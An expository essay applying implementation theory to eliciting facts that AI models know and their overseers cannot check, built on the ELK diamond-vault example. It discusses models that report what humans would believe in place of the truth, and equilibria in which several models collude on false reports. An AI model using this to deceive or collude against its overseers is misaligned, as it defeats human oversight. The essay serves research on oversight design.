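# Implementation theory and the elicitation of facts that AI models know and their overseers do not

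## The overseer's problem stated as a design problem

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies how a designer can make a decision depend on a fact that only other people know, when those people have interests of their own. The designer cannot make them candid by asking, but can set rules for which messages each person may send and what happens after every possible combination of messages. The theory works out when there are rules that would lead self-interested people to the decision the designer would have made knowing the fact. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes the wider field as the engineering side of economics. Most economists start from an institution and predict its results, whereas a mechanism designer starts from the result and looks for an institution that would produce it.

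The framework comes from Leonid Hurwicz, who had followed the 1930s debate over whether central planning could match free markets and was frustrated that neither side defined its terms. In papers of 1960 and 1972, he defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a fixed rule for turning them into an outcome, and he introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that honest reporting be in each participant's own interest. Even when a mechanism meets this requirement, dishonest ways of behaving may be just as stable as honest reporting. The economics prize committee's *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) credits Eric Maskin's 1977 working paper with the first general solution to this problem, and implementation theory grew out of that paper.

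In this literature the agents always know more than the designer. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a house renovation in which the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court that later has to settle their dispute does not. People who oversee AI models may be in the court's position if the models come to know things about the world that no human can verify. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, an agenda for outside researchers, the UK's AI Security Institute treats this as open research. It asks for mechanisms that steer strategic AI agents towards desirable equilibria, and lists collusion between models among the unsolved problems.

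### A diamond, a camera and a plan nobody can follow

The standard example of such a fact comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure runs through many candidate sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

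A person can follow some of these plans, but many are far too complicated, and one of those may have swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor anticipated what the camera would show after the tampering, so its internal computation must account for the tampering somewhere. In that sense the model knows the diamond is gone, while the overseer has to keep or reject the plan without knowing this.

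An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions by attaching a second output, the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation. Humans label the answers to questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in cases simple enough that they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in the hard cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training.

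A **direct translator** is a trained reporter that translates the predictor's own representation of the room into human terms. It answers "stolen" when the predictor has represented a theft, no matter how good the footage looks.

A **human simulator** is a trained reporter that gives the answer a human would believe after seeing the same observations. It answers "safe" whenever the footage would convince a human that this is true, regardless of what the predictor has represented.

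The two reporters give the same answer in every case that the humans label correctly, so they have the same training loss and the labels do not favour either one. If the humans sometimes err, the human simulator reproduces their errors and scores better than the direct translator. Cases in which the diamond is gone but the footage looks fine would distinguish the two reporters, but the overseer does not know the correct labels for those cases.

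Better labels postpone the problem but don't solve it. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone operate the vault, try to fool the human observers, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates the observers. It would not catch one that draws the best conclusion available within human concepts, because that reporter would see through any trick a human operator could devise and would fail only when the AI system later used physics that no human understands. AI assistants would let the operator devise more sophisticated tricks, but a reporter that could reason as well as the assisted operator would see through those too. They consider extra cameras worthwhile, but relying on them means adding sensors for as long as the search procedure keeps finding ways around them.

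These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they do not claim to know whether training would in fact produce the human simulator. The arguments do establish that good performance on the overseer's own labels is no evidence about the cases that matter.

The 2021 report has one predictor. Suppose instead that several models know what happened to the diamond, perhaps because different developers trained them and they all see the vault's sensor data. The overseer still cannot check any answer against the truth, but can compare the models' answers and make each model's reward depend on what the others report.

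### The vault in the economists' terms

The **state** is the fact to be elicited. In the vault example, it has two possible values, safe and stolen, and the footage is the same in both. The **agents** are the parties that know the state and send messages, which here are the models.

An **outcome** is everything that the overseer's rules settle: a decision, keep or reject, together with a reward for each model. With two models, (keep; 1, 0) is the outcome in which the overseer keeps the plan, rewards model 1 with one unit and gives model 2 nothing. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, use a setup of this kind, in which agent *i*'s utility is the value it attaches to the decision in the true state plus its payment:

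*uᵢ*(outcome, state) = *vᵢ*(decision, state) + *tᵢ*

An agent's **preferences** are the ranking of outcomes that this utility produces, and the ranking may differ from one state to the other. For a model, *tᵢ* is the reward the overseer gives, and *vᵢ* covers any leaning the model has about the decision itself, such as towards keeping plans it helped to write. "Prefers" means that the model's behaviour tends towards the outcomes ranked higher, and does not imply that the model has feelings.

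The **target rule** specifies the decision the overseer wants in each state, which is to keep the plan if the diamond is safe and reject it if the diamond is stolen. Economists call it a social choice function because their designer usually chooses on behalf of a society. The overseer uses the rewards as a means to the right decision.

A **mechanism** consists of the messages that each model may send and the rule that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. The overseer must set the rule beforehand and stick to it. In Serrano's retelling of the judgment of Solomon, the king breaks his own rule. Two women claim a baby, both know which of them is the mother, and Solomon asks each to name her. If they agree, the woman they name gets the child; if they disagree, he will have it cut in half. The true mother, terrified, switches to naming the other woman. Solomon then gives the baby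 to the true mother, although his rule would give it to the impostor. If the impostor had foreseen this, she could have reacted the same way, and the king would have learned nothing. An overseer who runs the same mechanism thousands of times in training cannot count on surprising the models like this.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a combination of messages in which no agent would do better by changing its own message while the others keep theirs. Write *g* for the outcome rule and *m* for the messages. The pair (*m*₁, *m*₂) is a Nash equilibrium in a given state if, for every alternative message *m*₁′,

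*u*₁(*g*(*m*₁, *m*₂), state) ≥ *u*₁(*g*(*m*₁′, *m*₂), state)

and the same holds for model 2. Since utility can depend on the state, one mechanism can have different equilibria in different states, and the designer's whole hope rests on that.

Finally, the state is **common knowledge** when every model knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The classic results assume this, which is a stronger condition than each model knowing what happened to the diamond. A model could know what happened and still be unsure what the others know, and therefore unsure what they will report.

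### Paying two models to agree

In the simplest mechanism that uses a second model, two models each report "safe" or "stolen" without seeing the other's report. Each earns 1 if the reports match and 0 if they differ. The overseer keeps the plan if both report "safe" and otherwise rejects it. We assume for now that the models care only about reward, so *vᵢ* is zero.

Suppose the diamond is safe. If model 2 reports "safe", model 1 earns 1 by reporting "safe" and 0 by reporting "stolen", so it reports "safe". The same holds for model 2, so "safe, safe" is an equilibrium. But if model 2 reports "stolen", model 1 earns 1 by reporting "stolen" and 0 by truthfully reporting "safe", so "stolen, stolen" is also an equilibrium. The same two equilibria exist when the diamond is stolen, because the payoffs depend only on the reports.

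A full plan of behaviour has to cover both states. With two equilibria available in each, there are four plans in which neither model ever gains by deviating:

| Plan | Both report, if safe | Both report, if stolen | Decision, if safe | Decision, if stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "safe" | "stolen" | keep | reject |
| Always "safe" | "safe" | "safe" | keep | keep (wrong) |
| Always "stolen" | "stolen" | "stolen" | reject (wrong) | reject |
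| Reversed | "stolen" | "safe" | reject (wrong) | keep (wrong) |

(These are the pure plans, the ones without randomisation. In each state there is also an equilibrium in which both models flip a fair coin and earn ½ on average.)

All four plans give each model a reward of 1 in both states, and a model that departs alone from any of them loses that reward, so the truthful plan has no advantage in reward or stability. Raising the reward from 1 to 100 would strengthen every plan equally. Adding a third model doesn't help by itself either. Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, consider a designer who asks at least three agents for the state and ignores a lone dissenter. They find that this design also has a truthful equilibrium and many untruthful ones.

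The second row of the table should look familiar. Two direct translators would follow the truthful plan, but two human simulators, shown footage that would convince any human the diamond was safe, would both report "safe" whether or not it was there and receive full reward every time.

### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

A mechanism achieves **partial implementation** if some equilibrium gives the target outcome in every state. It achieves **full implementation** if every equilibrium gives the target outcome in every state (and there is at least one). The first row of the table shows that paying for agreement partially implements the overseer's target rule, and the other three rows show that it does not fully implement it. Economists do not all use these labels the same way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines "weak" implementation as requiring every equilibrium to be optimal,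 and "full" implementation as also requiring every optimal outcome to be an equilibrium. The Academy's two definitions are equivalent when each state has a single right outcome.

Much of mechanism design relies on partial implementation. One argument for it is that truth is the obvious choice for agents when there are several equilibria; Serrano mentions this focal quality as a reason why agents can learn the truthful equilibrium. Auctions give some reason to doubt this. Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that uniform-price auctions of divisible goods have equilibria in which the bidders tacitly divide the goods among themselves at a very low price, and the Academy cites Paul Klemperer's judgment that this kind of collusion plagued the UK electricity market. The focal argument looks weaker still for AI models, because reporting what a human would conclude from the footage is another obvious rule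 that every model can follow without consulting the others.

An overseer who could open the vault now and then might accept partial implementation, because they would eventually find the diamond missing after both models had reported "safe", and could then change the rules. An overseer who can never check would see the same two reports whether the models were being truthful about a diamond that is there or following the reversed plan after it was stolen. Counting reports over many vaults would help only if the overseer already knew how often undetectable thefts happen. The overseer therefore cannot find out which equilibrium the models are in, and needs a mechanism that works in any of them.

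Maskin gives an example in which such a mechanism exists. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants oil if they care mostly about the present (state 1) and gas if they care a lot about the future (state 2). Alice and Bob know which state holds, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks both of them which state holds, follows their answer if they agree, and flips a coin if they differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore flips a coin every time.

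Maskin's alternative never asks about the state. Alice chooses Top or Bottom, Bob chooses Left or Right, and their choices together pick the fuel:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1 Bob's ranking is nuclear, oil, coal, gas, so Left is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice ranks nuclear power last, so she responds with Top, and they get oil. In state 2 Alice's ranking is nuclear, gas, coal, oil, so Bottom is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob ranks nuclear power last, so he responds with Right, and they get gas. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it yields the fuel the authority wanted.

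The grid works because the consumers rank the fuels differently in the two states. Models that care only about reward prefer more of it to less whether the diamond is safe or stolen, so their ranking is the same in both states. Any mechanism the overseer designs is then the same game with the same equilibria, and no schedule of rewards can make all of them correct in both states. Full implementation requires at least one model to rank some outcomes differently when the diamond is stolen, and Maskin's condition specifies exactly how the ranking must change.

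## Maskin monotonicity: which facts can be elicited

Suppose the diamond is stolen and every model reports "safe". To disrupt this lie, the overseer needs an offer that at least one model would accept now but would refuse if the diamond were safe. Otherwise the offer would disrupt truthful reports too. Maskin monotonicity requires that such an offer exist for every pair of states in which the overseer wants different outcomes. Maskin proved in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999; working paper 1977) that a designer who relies on Nash equilibrium cannot fully implement any rule that fails this requirement.

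Write *f*(*s*) for the target outcome in state *s*. The target rule *f* is Maskin monotonic if, for every two states *s* and *s*′ with *f*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*′), there are a model *i* and an outcome *x* such that

*uᵢ*(*f*(*s*), *s*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*x*, *s*)  and  *uᵢ*(*x*, *s*′) > *uᵢ*(*f*(*s*), *s*′)

In state *s*, model *i* likes the target outcome at least as much as *x*, but in state *s*′ it prefers *x*. The two outcomes form a **test pair**, because the model's choice between them reveals the state. Chen and colleagues call an agent in this position a "whistle-blower".

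The condition has to hold in both directions. With *s* safe and *s*′ stolen, *x* is the offer that breaks a false report of "safe", or of "stolen" if the states are swapped. The overseer needs both, though they can come from different models.

Maskin and Sjöström state the same condition the other way round. An outcome that is the target in one state must remain the target when the state changes, provided it does not fall relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking.

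### Why no mechanism can do without it

Suppose an overseer has a mechanism that fully implements the vault rule, and the diamond is safe. Then some combination of messages, *m*\*, is an equilibrium that leads to "keep". If the other models' messages stay fixed as in *m*\*, there is a list of outcomes that model 1 can bring about through its choice of message. Since *m*\* is an equilibrium, model 1 prefers nothing on this list to "keep". The same is true of every other model and its own list.

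Now suppose the diamond is stolen. The overseer doesn't know this, so the mechanism doesn't change. The messages *m*\* still lead to "keep", and each model's list contains the same outcomes. Only the models' rankings of those outcomes can have changed. If no model now ranks anything on its list above "keep", *m*\* is still an equilibrium, and the overseer keeps a plan that lost the diamond. That contradicts full implementation. So some model's list must contain an outcome that the model now prefers to "keep" but didn't when the diamond was safe, which is what monotonicity requires.

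In symbols, let *Lᵢ*(*a*, *s*) be the set of outcomes that model *i* likes no better than *a* in state *s*, and let *Aᵢ* be model *i*'s list. If *m*\* is an equilibrium in *s* with outcome *a*, and *a* does not fall in anyone's ranking between *s* and *s*′, then for every model

*Aᵢ* ⊆ *Lᵢ*(*a*, *s*) ⊆ *Lᵢ*(*a*, *s*′)

The first inclusion holds because *m*\* is an equilibrium in *s*, and the second because *a* has not fallen. Together they imply that *m*\* is an equilibrium in *s*′.

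This proof holds whether the models send single words, long arguments or bids, and however large the penalties the overseer threatens. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Eric S. Maskin Awarded Nobel Prize in Economics* quotes Maskin as saying, "If a social goal violates monotonicity, then no mechanism can implement it". But the proof assumes that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Under stronger assumptions about behaviour, mechanisms that run in stages can implement some rules that violate monotonicity.

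Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. Maskin showed that with three or more agents, it is enough if the rule also meets a mild condition, that an outcome must be a target whenever all agents but one rank it first. Chen and colleagues drop this condition for designers who can use lotteries and payments, as the overseer of the vault can. They show that with two or more agents, a finite mechanism then fully implements a rule if and only if the rule is monotonic. So when an overseer can reward models that have common knowledge of the state, whether it can elicit a fact depends on whether the test pairs exist.

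### Models that care only about reward

No *x* can satisfy both inequalities if the models care only about reward that the overseer computes from their messages. The utility *uᵢ* is then the same in both states, so *x* would have to be both no better than *f*(*s*) and better than it. The rule is therefore monotonic only if the target outcome is the same in every state. The overseer can fully implement "always keep" or "always reject" without asking the models anything.

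Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, study a planner in this position, who can never observe the truth and can vary only payments that depend on messages. They describe it as well known that truthful reporting cannot be the only equilibrium when it is common knowledge that all agents are selfish.

Serrano proves that this limit also applies to other solution concepts, which are theories that predict which messages agents will send in a given game. He calls a solution concept invariant if it predicts the same outcomes under any two utility functions that represent the same preferences. Under any invariant concept, a designer can get different outcomes in two states only if some agent ranks some pair of outcomes differently in those states. Otherwise the game and the rankings are the same, so the predicted outcome is the same. Invariant concepts include dominant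 strategies, where each agent has a message that is best whatever the others do, and the standard refinements of Nash equilibrium.

Tolerating a few errors doesn't help either. Suppose some equilibrium leads to "keep" with probability *p*. The overseer wants *p* to be close to 1 when the diamond is safe and close to 0 when it is stolen, but the same equilibrium exists in both states, so *p* must be off by at least ½ in one of them. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2008) makes the general point that neither refinements of equilibrium nor approximate implementation helps when agents' preferences over outcomes don't vary with the state.

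Partial implementation is still possible, because models that know the state can use it to choose among the equilibria. For example, two models rewarded for agreeing can both plan to report the truth.

Serrano's result also leaves room for theories in which behaviour depends on more than the game and the preferences. Training starts from models that already have habits, possibly including a habit of answering truthfully, and its outcome may depend on that starting point. If truthful reporting prevails because of the starting point, the rewards alone do not explain it, since they would have supported the false reports equally well.

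### Three cases in which every model wants the plan kept

Now let the models care about the decision as well as the reward. Suppose they all helped to write the plan and want the overseer to keep it, whether or not the diamond is still there. Rejection is worth 0 to them in both states. The cases differ only in how much keeping the plan is worth:

| | Keeping, if safe | Keeping, if stolen | Offer that breaks a false "safe" | Offer that breaks a false "stolen" |
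|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 | 1 | reject, plus 2 | keep, minus 2 |
| Case B | 1 | 3 | none | none |
| Case C | 2 | 2 | none | none |

**Case A.** These models like the plan better if it worked, but they want to keep it in both states. If the overseer asked one of them and acted on the answer, the model would therefore say "safe" in both. But it would give up more to keep the plan in the state where the plan worked.

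Suppose the models all report "safe" and the overseer is about to keep the plan. The overseer offers one model a choice: let the plan stand, or have it rejected and receive a payment of 2. If the diamond is safe, the model gets 3 by declining the offer and 2 by accepting, so it declines. If the diamond is stolen, it gets 1 by declining and 2 by accepting, so it accepts, and a false "safe" therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

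Suppose instead that they all report "stolen" and one of them is offered "keep, minus 2". Accepting gives that model 1 − 2 = −1 if the report is true, which is worse than the 0 it gets from rejection, and 3 − 2 = 1 if the report is false, which is better. Both directions of the condition hold, so the target rule is monotonic.

An overseer willing to pay could use just one case A model. Given a choice between "keep" and "reject, plus 2", the model picks the right decision in both states, and the overseer pays 2 whenever the diamond is gone. Matsushima and Noda note that work on auctions and implementation has relied on menus of this kind. With more models, the overseer can avoid the expense. In the mechanism of Chen and colleagues, the offers only need to be available in case of a false report, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

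The offers in case A have to lie between the two values of the plan, 1 and 3. If a model's stake in the plan were a million times larger, an offer that rejects the plan for certain would have to grow with it, which is a problem if training rewards have an upper limit. A lottery keeps the offer small. Instead of "reject, plus 2", the overseer can offer to reject the plan with probability 1 in 100 and give a reward of 0.02 either way. When the diamond is safe, this is worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.02 = 2.99, slightly less than the 3 from keeping the plan. When it is stolen, the offer is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.02 = 1.01, slightly more than 1. But the lottery also shrinks the model's gain from exposing the lie from 1 to 0.01. A perfectly rational agent would still respond to a gain that small, but a noisy training process might never pick it up.

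**Case B.** These models gain from the theft, and this reverses the direction in which their valuation moves. The most general offer the overseer can make from these ingredients is to keep the plan with probability *p*, reject it otherwise, and add a reward *t*, which may be negative. A case B model values this offer at *p* + *t* if the diamond is safe and at 3*p* + *t* if it is stolen. To break a false "safe" without disturbing a true one, the offer must satisfy

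*p* + *t* ≤ 1  and  3*p* + *t* > 3

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2*p* > 2, so *p* would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. To break a false "stolen", the offer must satisfy

3*p* + *t* ≤ 0  and  *p* + *t* > 0

which gives 2*p* < 0, and that is impossible too. Any mechanism that has an equilibrium with the right decision in one state therefore has an equilibrium with the wrong decision in the other. Larger rewards cannot change this, because *t* drops out of the subtraction.

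The same algebra works for any values. If keeping the plan is worth *a* when the diamond is safe and *b* when it is stolen, the test pairs exist exactly when *a* > *b*. If the value of rejecting it also varies with the state, *a* and *b* should instead measure how much better keeping is than rejecting. With only these outcomes available, the overseer needs a model for which keeping the plan is worth more when the diamond is safe.

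A case B model's preferences still reverse between the two states. Given a choice between "keep" and "reject, plus 2", it chooses "reject, plus 2" when the diamond is safe and "keep" when the diamond is stolen. Its choice reveals the state, but an overseer who carries out that choice makes the wrong decision in both states. An overseer who infers the state from the choice and then does the opposite has changed the rule, and models that expect this will choose differently.

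Mechanisms that run in stages can exploit this reversal. So can an overseer who is willing to make deliberate mistakes, an approach that economists call virtual implementation and that Serrano traces to Matsushima in 1988 and Abreu and Sen in 1991. Suppose the overseer changes the target rule slightly:

- If the diamond is safe, keep the plan with probability 99%, and otherwise reject it and pay the model 2.
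- If the diamond is stolen, reject the plan with probability 99%, and otherwise keep it.

If everyone falsely reports "safe", the altered target is worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 2 = 2.99 to a case B model, which would prefer "keep" for certain, worth 3. When the diamond really is safe, "keep" for certain is worth 1 and the altered target is worth 1.01, so the model has no reason to challenge the truthful report. Similarly, the model would challenge a false "stolen" report if offered "reject" for certain instead of "reject" with a 1% chance of receiving 2. The altered rule is monotonic, although the original was not.

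The drawback is that one time in a hundred the overseer has to keep a plan even though every model has truthfully reported that the diamond is gone. Kartik and Tercieux object to virtual implementation because the unwanted outcome, though unlikely, can be arbitrarily bad. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, adds that the people concerned may refuse to carry out that outcome, and that the mechanism fails if the participants foresee the refusal. Both objections apply fully to an overseer who asked in order to avoid a catastrophic plan.

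**Case C.** These models want the plan kept just as much whether or not the diamond is there. An offer of *p* and *t* is worth 2*p* + *t* to them in either state, so their choices between offers cannot depend on the state. Models that care only about reward are the special case in which keeping the plan is worth 0 in both states. Stages and deliberate mistakes do not help, because they require a preference reversal between the states and there is none.

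Real groups of models might be mixed, but monotonicity requires only that *some* model's preferences reverse, so one case A model is enough, however many case B and case C models there are. If nine models gain from the theft and one prefers the plan to have worked, the overseer directs the offers to that one, and the other nine cannot keep "safe" as the outcome when it is false. A majority vote among the same ten models would have kept the plan every time.

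But the overseer has to know which model that is. In this theory, the designer knows what every agent would want in every state but not which state has occurred. Suppose an overseer has a single model that might be case A or case B. A case A model values keeping at 3 when the diamond is safe, and a case B model values keeping at 3 when it is stolen. The two situations call for opposite decisions but produce identical preferences, so by Serrano's result no mechanism can tell them apart. Adding more models of unknown type doesn't solve the problem, because they could all be case A with a safe diamond or all be case B with a stolen one.

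Maskin and Sjöström report an extreme case from voting, in which the designer must allow for every strict ranking of the outcomes and at least three outcomes are each the target in some state. A monotonic rule with one target outcome per state must then follow the preferences of a single agent. The positive results depend heavily on the designer's knowledge of what agents could want, and developers have no settled way to learn this about a model. Asking the model would not solve the problem, since a case B model has every reason to describe itself as case A.

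### Solomon's judgement

Solomon's rule, to give the baby to its mother, is the classic example of one that fails the condition. Serrano calls the two women Ann and Beth, and gives their preferences over four outcomes, from best to worst:

| | If Ann is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's ranking** | Ann gets the baby; Beth gets the baby; the baby is cut in half; everyone dies | Ann gets the baby; the baby is cut in half; Beth gets the baby; everyone dies |
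| **Beth's ranking** | Beth gets the baby; the baby is cut in half; Ann gets the baby; everyone dies | Beth gets the baby; Ann gets the baby; the baby is cut in half; everyone dies |

Each woman's first choice is to have the baby herself. If she can't, the true mother would rather the other woman have it than see it cut in half, while the impostor would rather see it cut in half.

When Ann is the mother, the target is "Ann gets the baby". If Beth is the mother instead, Ann still ranks this outcome first, and Beth ranks it second rather than third. It has not fallen relative to any other outcome in either woman's ranking, so monotonicity would require it to remain the target, but Solomon now wants to give the baby to Beth. Any mechanism with an equilibrium in which Ann gets the baby when she is the mother has the same equilibrium when she is the impostor. By symmetry, the same is true of Beth.

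Solomon is right that the two women feel differently about the sword, and their preferences do reverse when the state changes. But as in case B, the reversal gives no one a reason to challenge a false report. It makes the old target outcome *more* acceptable to Beth, just as the theft makes keeping the plan more attractive to a case B model.

Artemov describes a 1989 solution to the king's problem by Jacob Glazer and Albert Ma, who changed the problem by letting the women pay money and assuming that the true mother values the child more. They use a two-stage mechanism, but their assumption also restores monotonicity, provided that a woman who doesn't get the child values that outcome at zero in both states. Ann's value for the child is then lower when she is not the mother, which makes her a case A claimant. She would accept a payment between the two values to give up a false claim, but not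 to give up a true one. Artemov objects that nothing in the story supports the assumption, since the impostor may be as eager to have the baby as the mother is. If she is, the women are back in case C as far as money is concerned.

Artemov's own solution uses time. He assumes that if the other woman is going to get the child, the true mother wants the handover to happen as soon as possible, for the child's sake, while the impostor wants it as late as possible. Adding time to the outcomes does not alone make Solomon's rule monotonic, because an immediate handover cannot happen any sooner. Artemov therefore has the king hand over the child after a short delay, which can be shortened. Suppose Ann is the mother but both women have named Beth. Ann can halve the delay before Beth receives the child by changing part of her report. She prefers this, so the false report is not an equilibrium. If Beth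 were the mother, Ann would not want to halve the delay, so she would leave the truthful report unchanged.

The method resembles the 1% of deliberate mistakes in case B. Both replace the rule the designer wants with a slightly different one, chosen so that a reversal works against a false report. A delay is a much gentler change, because the right woman always gets the child in the end. An overseer could look for a similarly small change, such as one to when or how the vault carries out a decision, that a model would prefer in one state and not in the other. This would still depend on the model having preferences about something besides reward.

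### What can make a fact matter to a model

Case A depends on **stakes in the world**, meaning that the model must care whether the diamond is there, and in the right direction. Developers may train some models that do, deliberately or not. Training a model to care only about its reward would remove this possibility, however obedient it was in other respects.

A second possibility is **evidence**. In the standard theory, agents can send any message in any state at no cost. Kartik and Tercieux drop this assumption. In their model an agent's utility can take the form

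*uᵢ*(outcome, state) − *cᵢ*(evidence, state)

where *cᵢ* is the cost of producing a piece of evidence, which may be prohibitive in some states. Their example is a worker who can show the output he has produced but cannot show more than that. Two states in which agents rank every outcome identically can then differ in what the agents are able to show. A model might, for instance, be able to point to a sensor record that would not exist if the diamond were gone. An overseer who can sometimes open the vault and pay according to what is inside changes the problem in a related way, because the reward for a given report then depends on the state.

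A **taste for honesty** has the same effect without any evidence. If Case C models had even a very slight preference against making false reports, reporting "safe" would be slightly less attractive to them when the diamond is stolen than when it is safe, so they would no longer be playing the same game in both states.

The last possibility is **beliefs about other models**. Matsushima and Noda show that their payment rule can make truthful reporting the only equilibrium even when all the agents are selfish and all know that they are, provided that this is not common knowledge. It is enough that, somewhere in the chain of beliefs about beliefs, there is a suspicion that some agent might be honest. Beliefs can also vary with the fact when the models have seen different parts of the evidence. A model that saw signs of a theft will tend to expect that others saw them too, so the report it expects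 to earn the most reward can change with the state even though it cares only about reward.

Even when the models' stakes supply test pairs, the overseer has to make the right offer to the right model without knowing which reports are false. Maskin's mechanism does this by comparing the reports of three or more models.

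## Simultaneous reports from three or more models

In Maskin's mechanism the models all send one message at the same time. Each message has three parts: a claim about the state, an outcome the model would like, and a whole number. Call a message plain if its number is zero. The overseer then applies whichever of these rules fits:

1. If every message is plain and they all name the same state, the overseer carries out the target outcome for that state.
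2. If all models but one send plain messages naming the same state, the odd one out can have the outcome it asked for, provided that outcome would be no better for it than the target outcome if the others were telling the truth. If it asked for something better than that, the overseer carries out the target outcome.
3. In every other case, the model with the highest number gets the outcome it asked for, whatever that is. A fixed order settles ties.

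Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, describes this three-way split as the generic form of most mechanisms for full implementation.

Rule 2 uses the test pairs. The overseer does not know the true state, so it uses the state that the other models announced to limit what a dissenter can get. A dissenter therefore gains nothing if the others are honest. If they are lying, monotonicity ensures that at least one model can gain by dissenting. Rule 3 keeps the models from settling on any other combination of reports, because a model that loses the contest can always name a higher number.

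This design underlies Maskin's result that, with three or more agents, monotonicity is enough for full implementation if a second condition, **no veto power**, also holds. No veto power means that an outcome is the target whenever all agents but one rank it first. Suppose the models' messages trigger rule 2 or rule 3 and produce a wrong outcome. All the models except perhaps one could then get whatever they want by naming a high number. They will keep their messages only if they already have their favourite outcome, and no veto power ensures that an outcome favoured by that many models is the right one.

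The no-veto-power condition can fail in the vault example. Take three case A models, to which keeping the plan is worth 3 if the diamond is safe and 1 if it is stolen, with rejection worth 0. If the overseer could only keep or reject, all three would rank "keep" first even after a theft, and all would be content with a contest that ended in "keep". Rewards solve this problem only if they are scarce. Suppose the overseer can give or take up to 5 units, but only from one model at a time. Each model's favourite outcome is then "keep, plus 5 for me", so no two models share a favourite and the condition holds trivially. If the overseer could reward all three at once, "keep, plus 5 for everyone" would be a shared favourite in both states, and the models could settle on it after a theft. The overseer gives up little or nothing by granting rewards in training, so it would have to limit them deliberately.

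### Three case A models

Suppose the diamond is safe and all three models plainly report "safe". The overseer keeps the plan and each model gets a payoff of 3. If model 1 dissents, it can claim only outcomes worth at most 3 to it when the diamond is safe, so it gains nothing by dissenting.

Now suppose the diamond is stolen and all three models still report "safe". The overseer keeps the plan, and each model gets 1. Model 1 can again claim anything that would be worth at most 3 to it if the diamond were safe. "Reject, plus 3" is exactly at that limit. It is also worth 3 to model 1 now that the diamond is stolen, which is more than 1, so model 1 claims it. The other two models then get 0 and would rather start the number contest, which has no equilibrium either. The only plain reports that form an equilibrium are three reports of "stolen".

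| Diamond | All three report | Each gets | Best claim for a lone dissenter | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "safe" | 3 | worth 3 | yes |
| Stolen | "safe" | 1 | "reject, plus 3", worth 3 | no |
| Stolen | "stolen" | 0 | worth 0 | yes |
| Safe | "stolen" | 0 | "keep, minus 1", worth 2 | no |

After a theft, the three models would each get 1 if they all lied and 0 if they all told the truth. The lie fails because any one model gains 2 by departing from it alone. This assumes that a model can change its message while the others keep theirs, which may not be true of copies of one model.

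### Why three, and what can be done with two

If two of three models report "safe" and the third reports "stolen", the overseer knows whose claim to restrict. With only two models, there is no majority. If model 1 reports "safe" and model 2 reports "stolen", either the diamond is safe and model 2 is lying, or it is stolen and model 1 is lying. The overseer's response has to deter both lies, so it must be no better for model 2 than "keep" if the diamond is safe, and no better for model 1 than "reject" if it is stolen.

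In the vault example, the overseer can do this by fining both models whenever they disagree. But that would also punish a model for exposing a shared lie. If both models falsely report "safe" and one switches to "stolen", the overseer can't tell which of them is lying. With two models, then, a challenge has to be a different kind of message from a contrary report. Chen and colleagues' mechanism uses a separate challenge message, which is how it works with only two agents.

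Their results for two agents are still weaker in places. When a rule allows several acceptable outcomes in a state, they can guarantee with two agents that every equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome, but some acceptable outcomes may not result from any equilibrium. This does not affect an overseer who wants one definite decision in each state. With two agents, their version that needs only tiny fines also requires an outcome that is the worst for both agents in every state.

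### The number contest

Economists have objected for decades to how rule 3 eliminates bad equilibria. Any number in its game loses to a higher one, so the game has no pure equilibrium when the agents want different things. Chen and colleagues trace this critique to Matthew Jackson in 1992. It applies with some force to AI models, because their outputs have a maximum length. If there is a highest number that a model can write, several models can name it, and the reasoning that ruled out a stable contest no longer works. Some designs use a "modulo game", in which agents pick from a finite set of numbers and the sum determines who gets to choose. This game also has no pure equilibrium when the agents' favourites differ.

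A finite game always has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. In a **mixed equilibrium**, at least some agents choose among messages at random, and no agent can gain by changing its own strategy. Much of the older literature ignored mixed equilibria. Ignoring them would be odd for language models, which normally sample their answers.

Jackson found a monotonic rule that no finite mechanism can implement once mixed equilibria are counted. There are two agents and four outcomes, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. In one of the two states the designer wants *c*, but both agents like *c* and *d* least, and one of them likes *a* best while the other likes *b* best. Any finite mechanism that handles the pure equilibria correctly also has a mixed one in which *a* or *b* sometimes happens. Each agent tries to get its favorite of the two, and neither has a reason to switch to an outcome that both of them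 like less. The vault example is somewhat similar, because after a theft the overseer wants the decision that every case A model likes least. Being able to add payments helps in both examples.

### Replacing the contest

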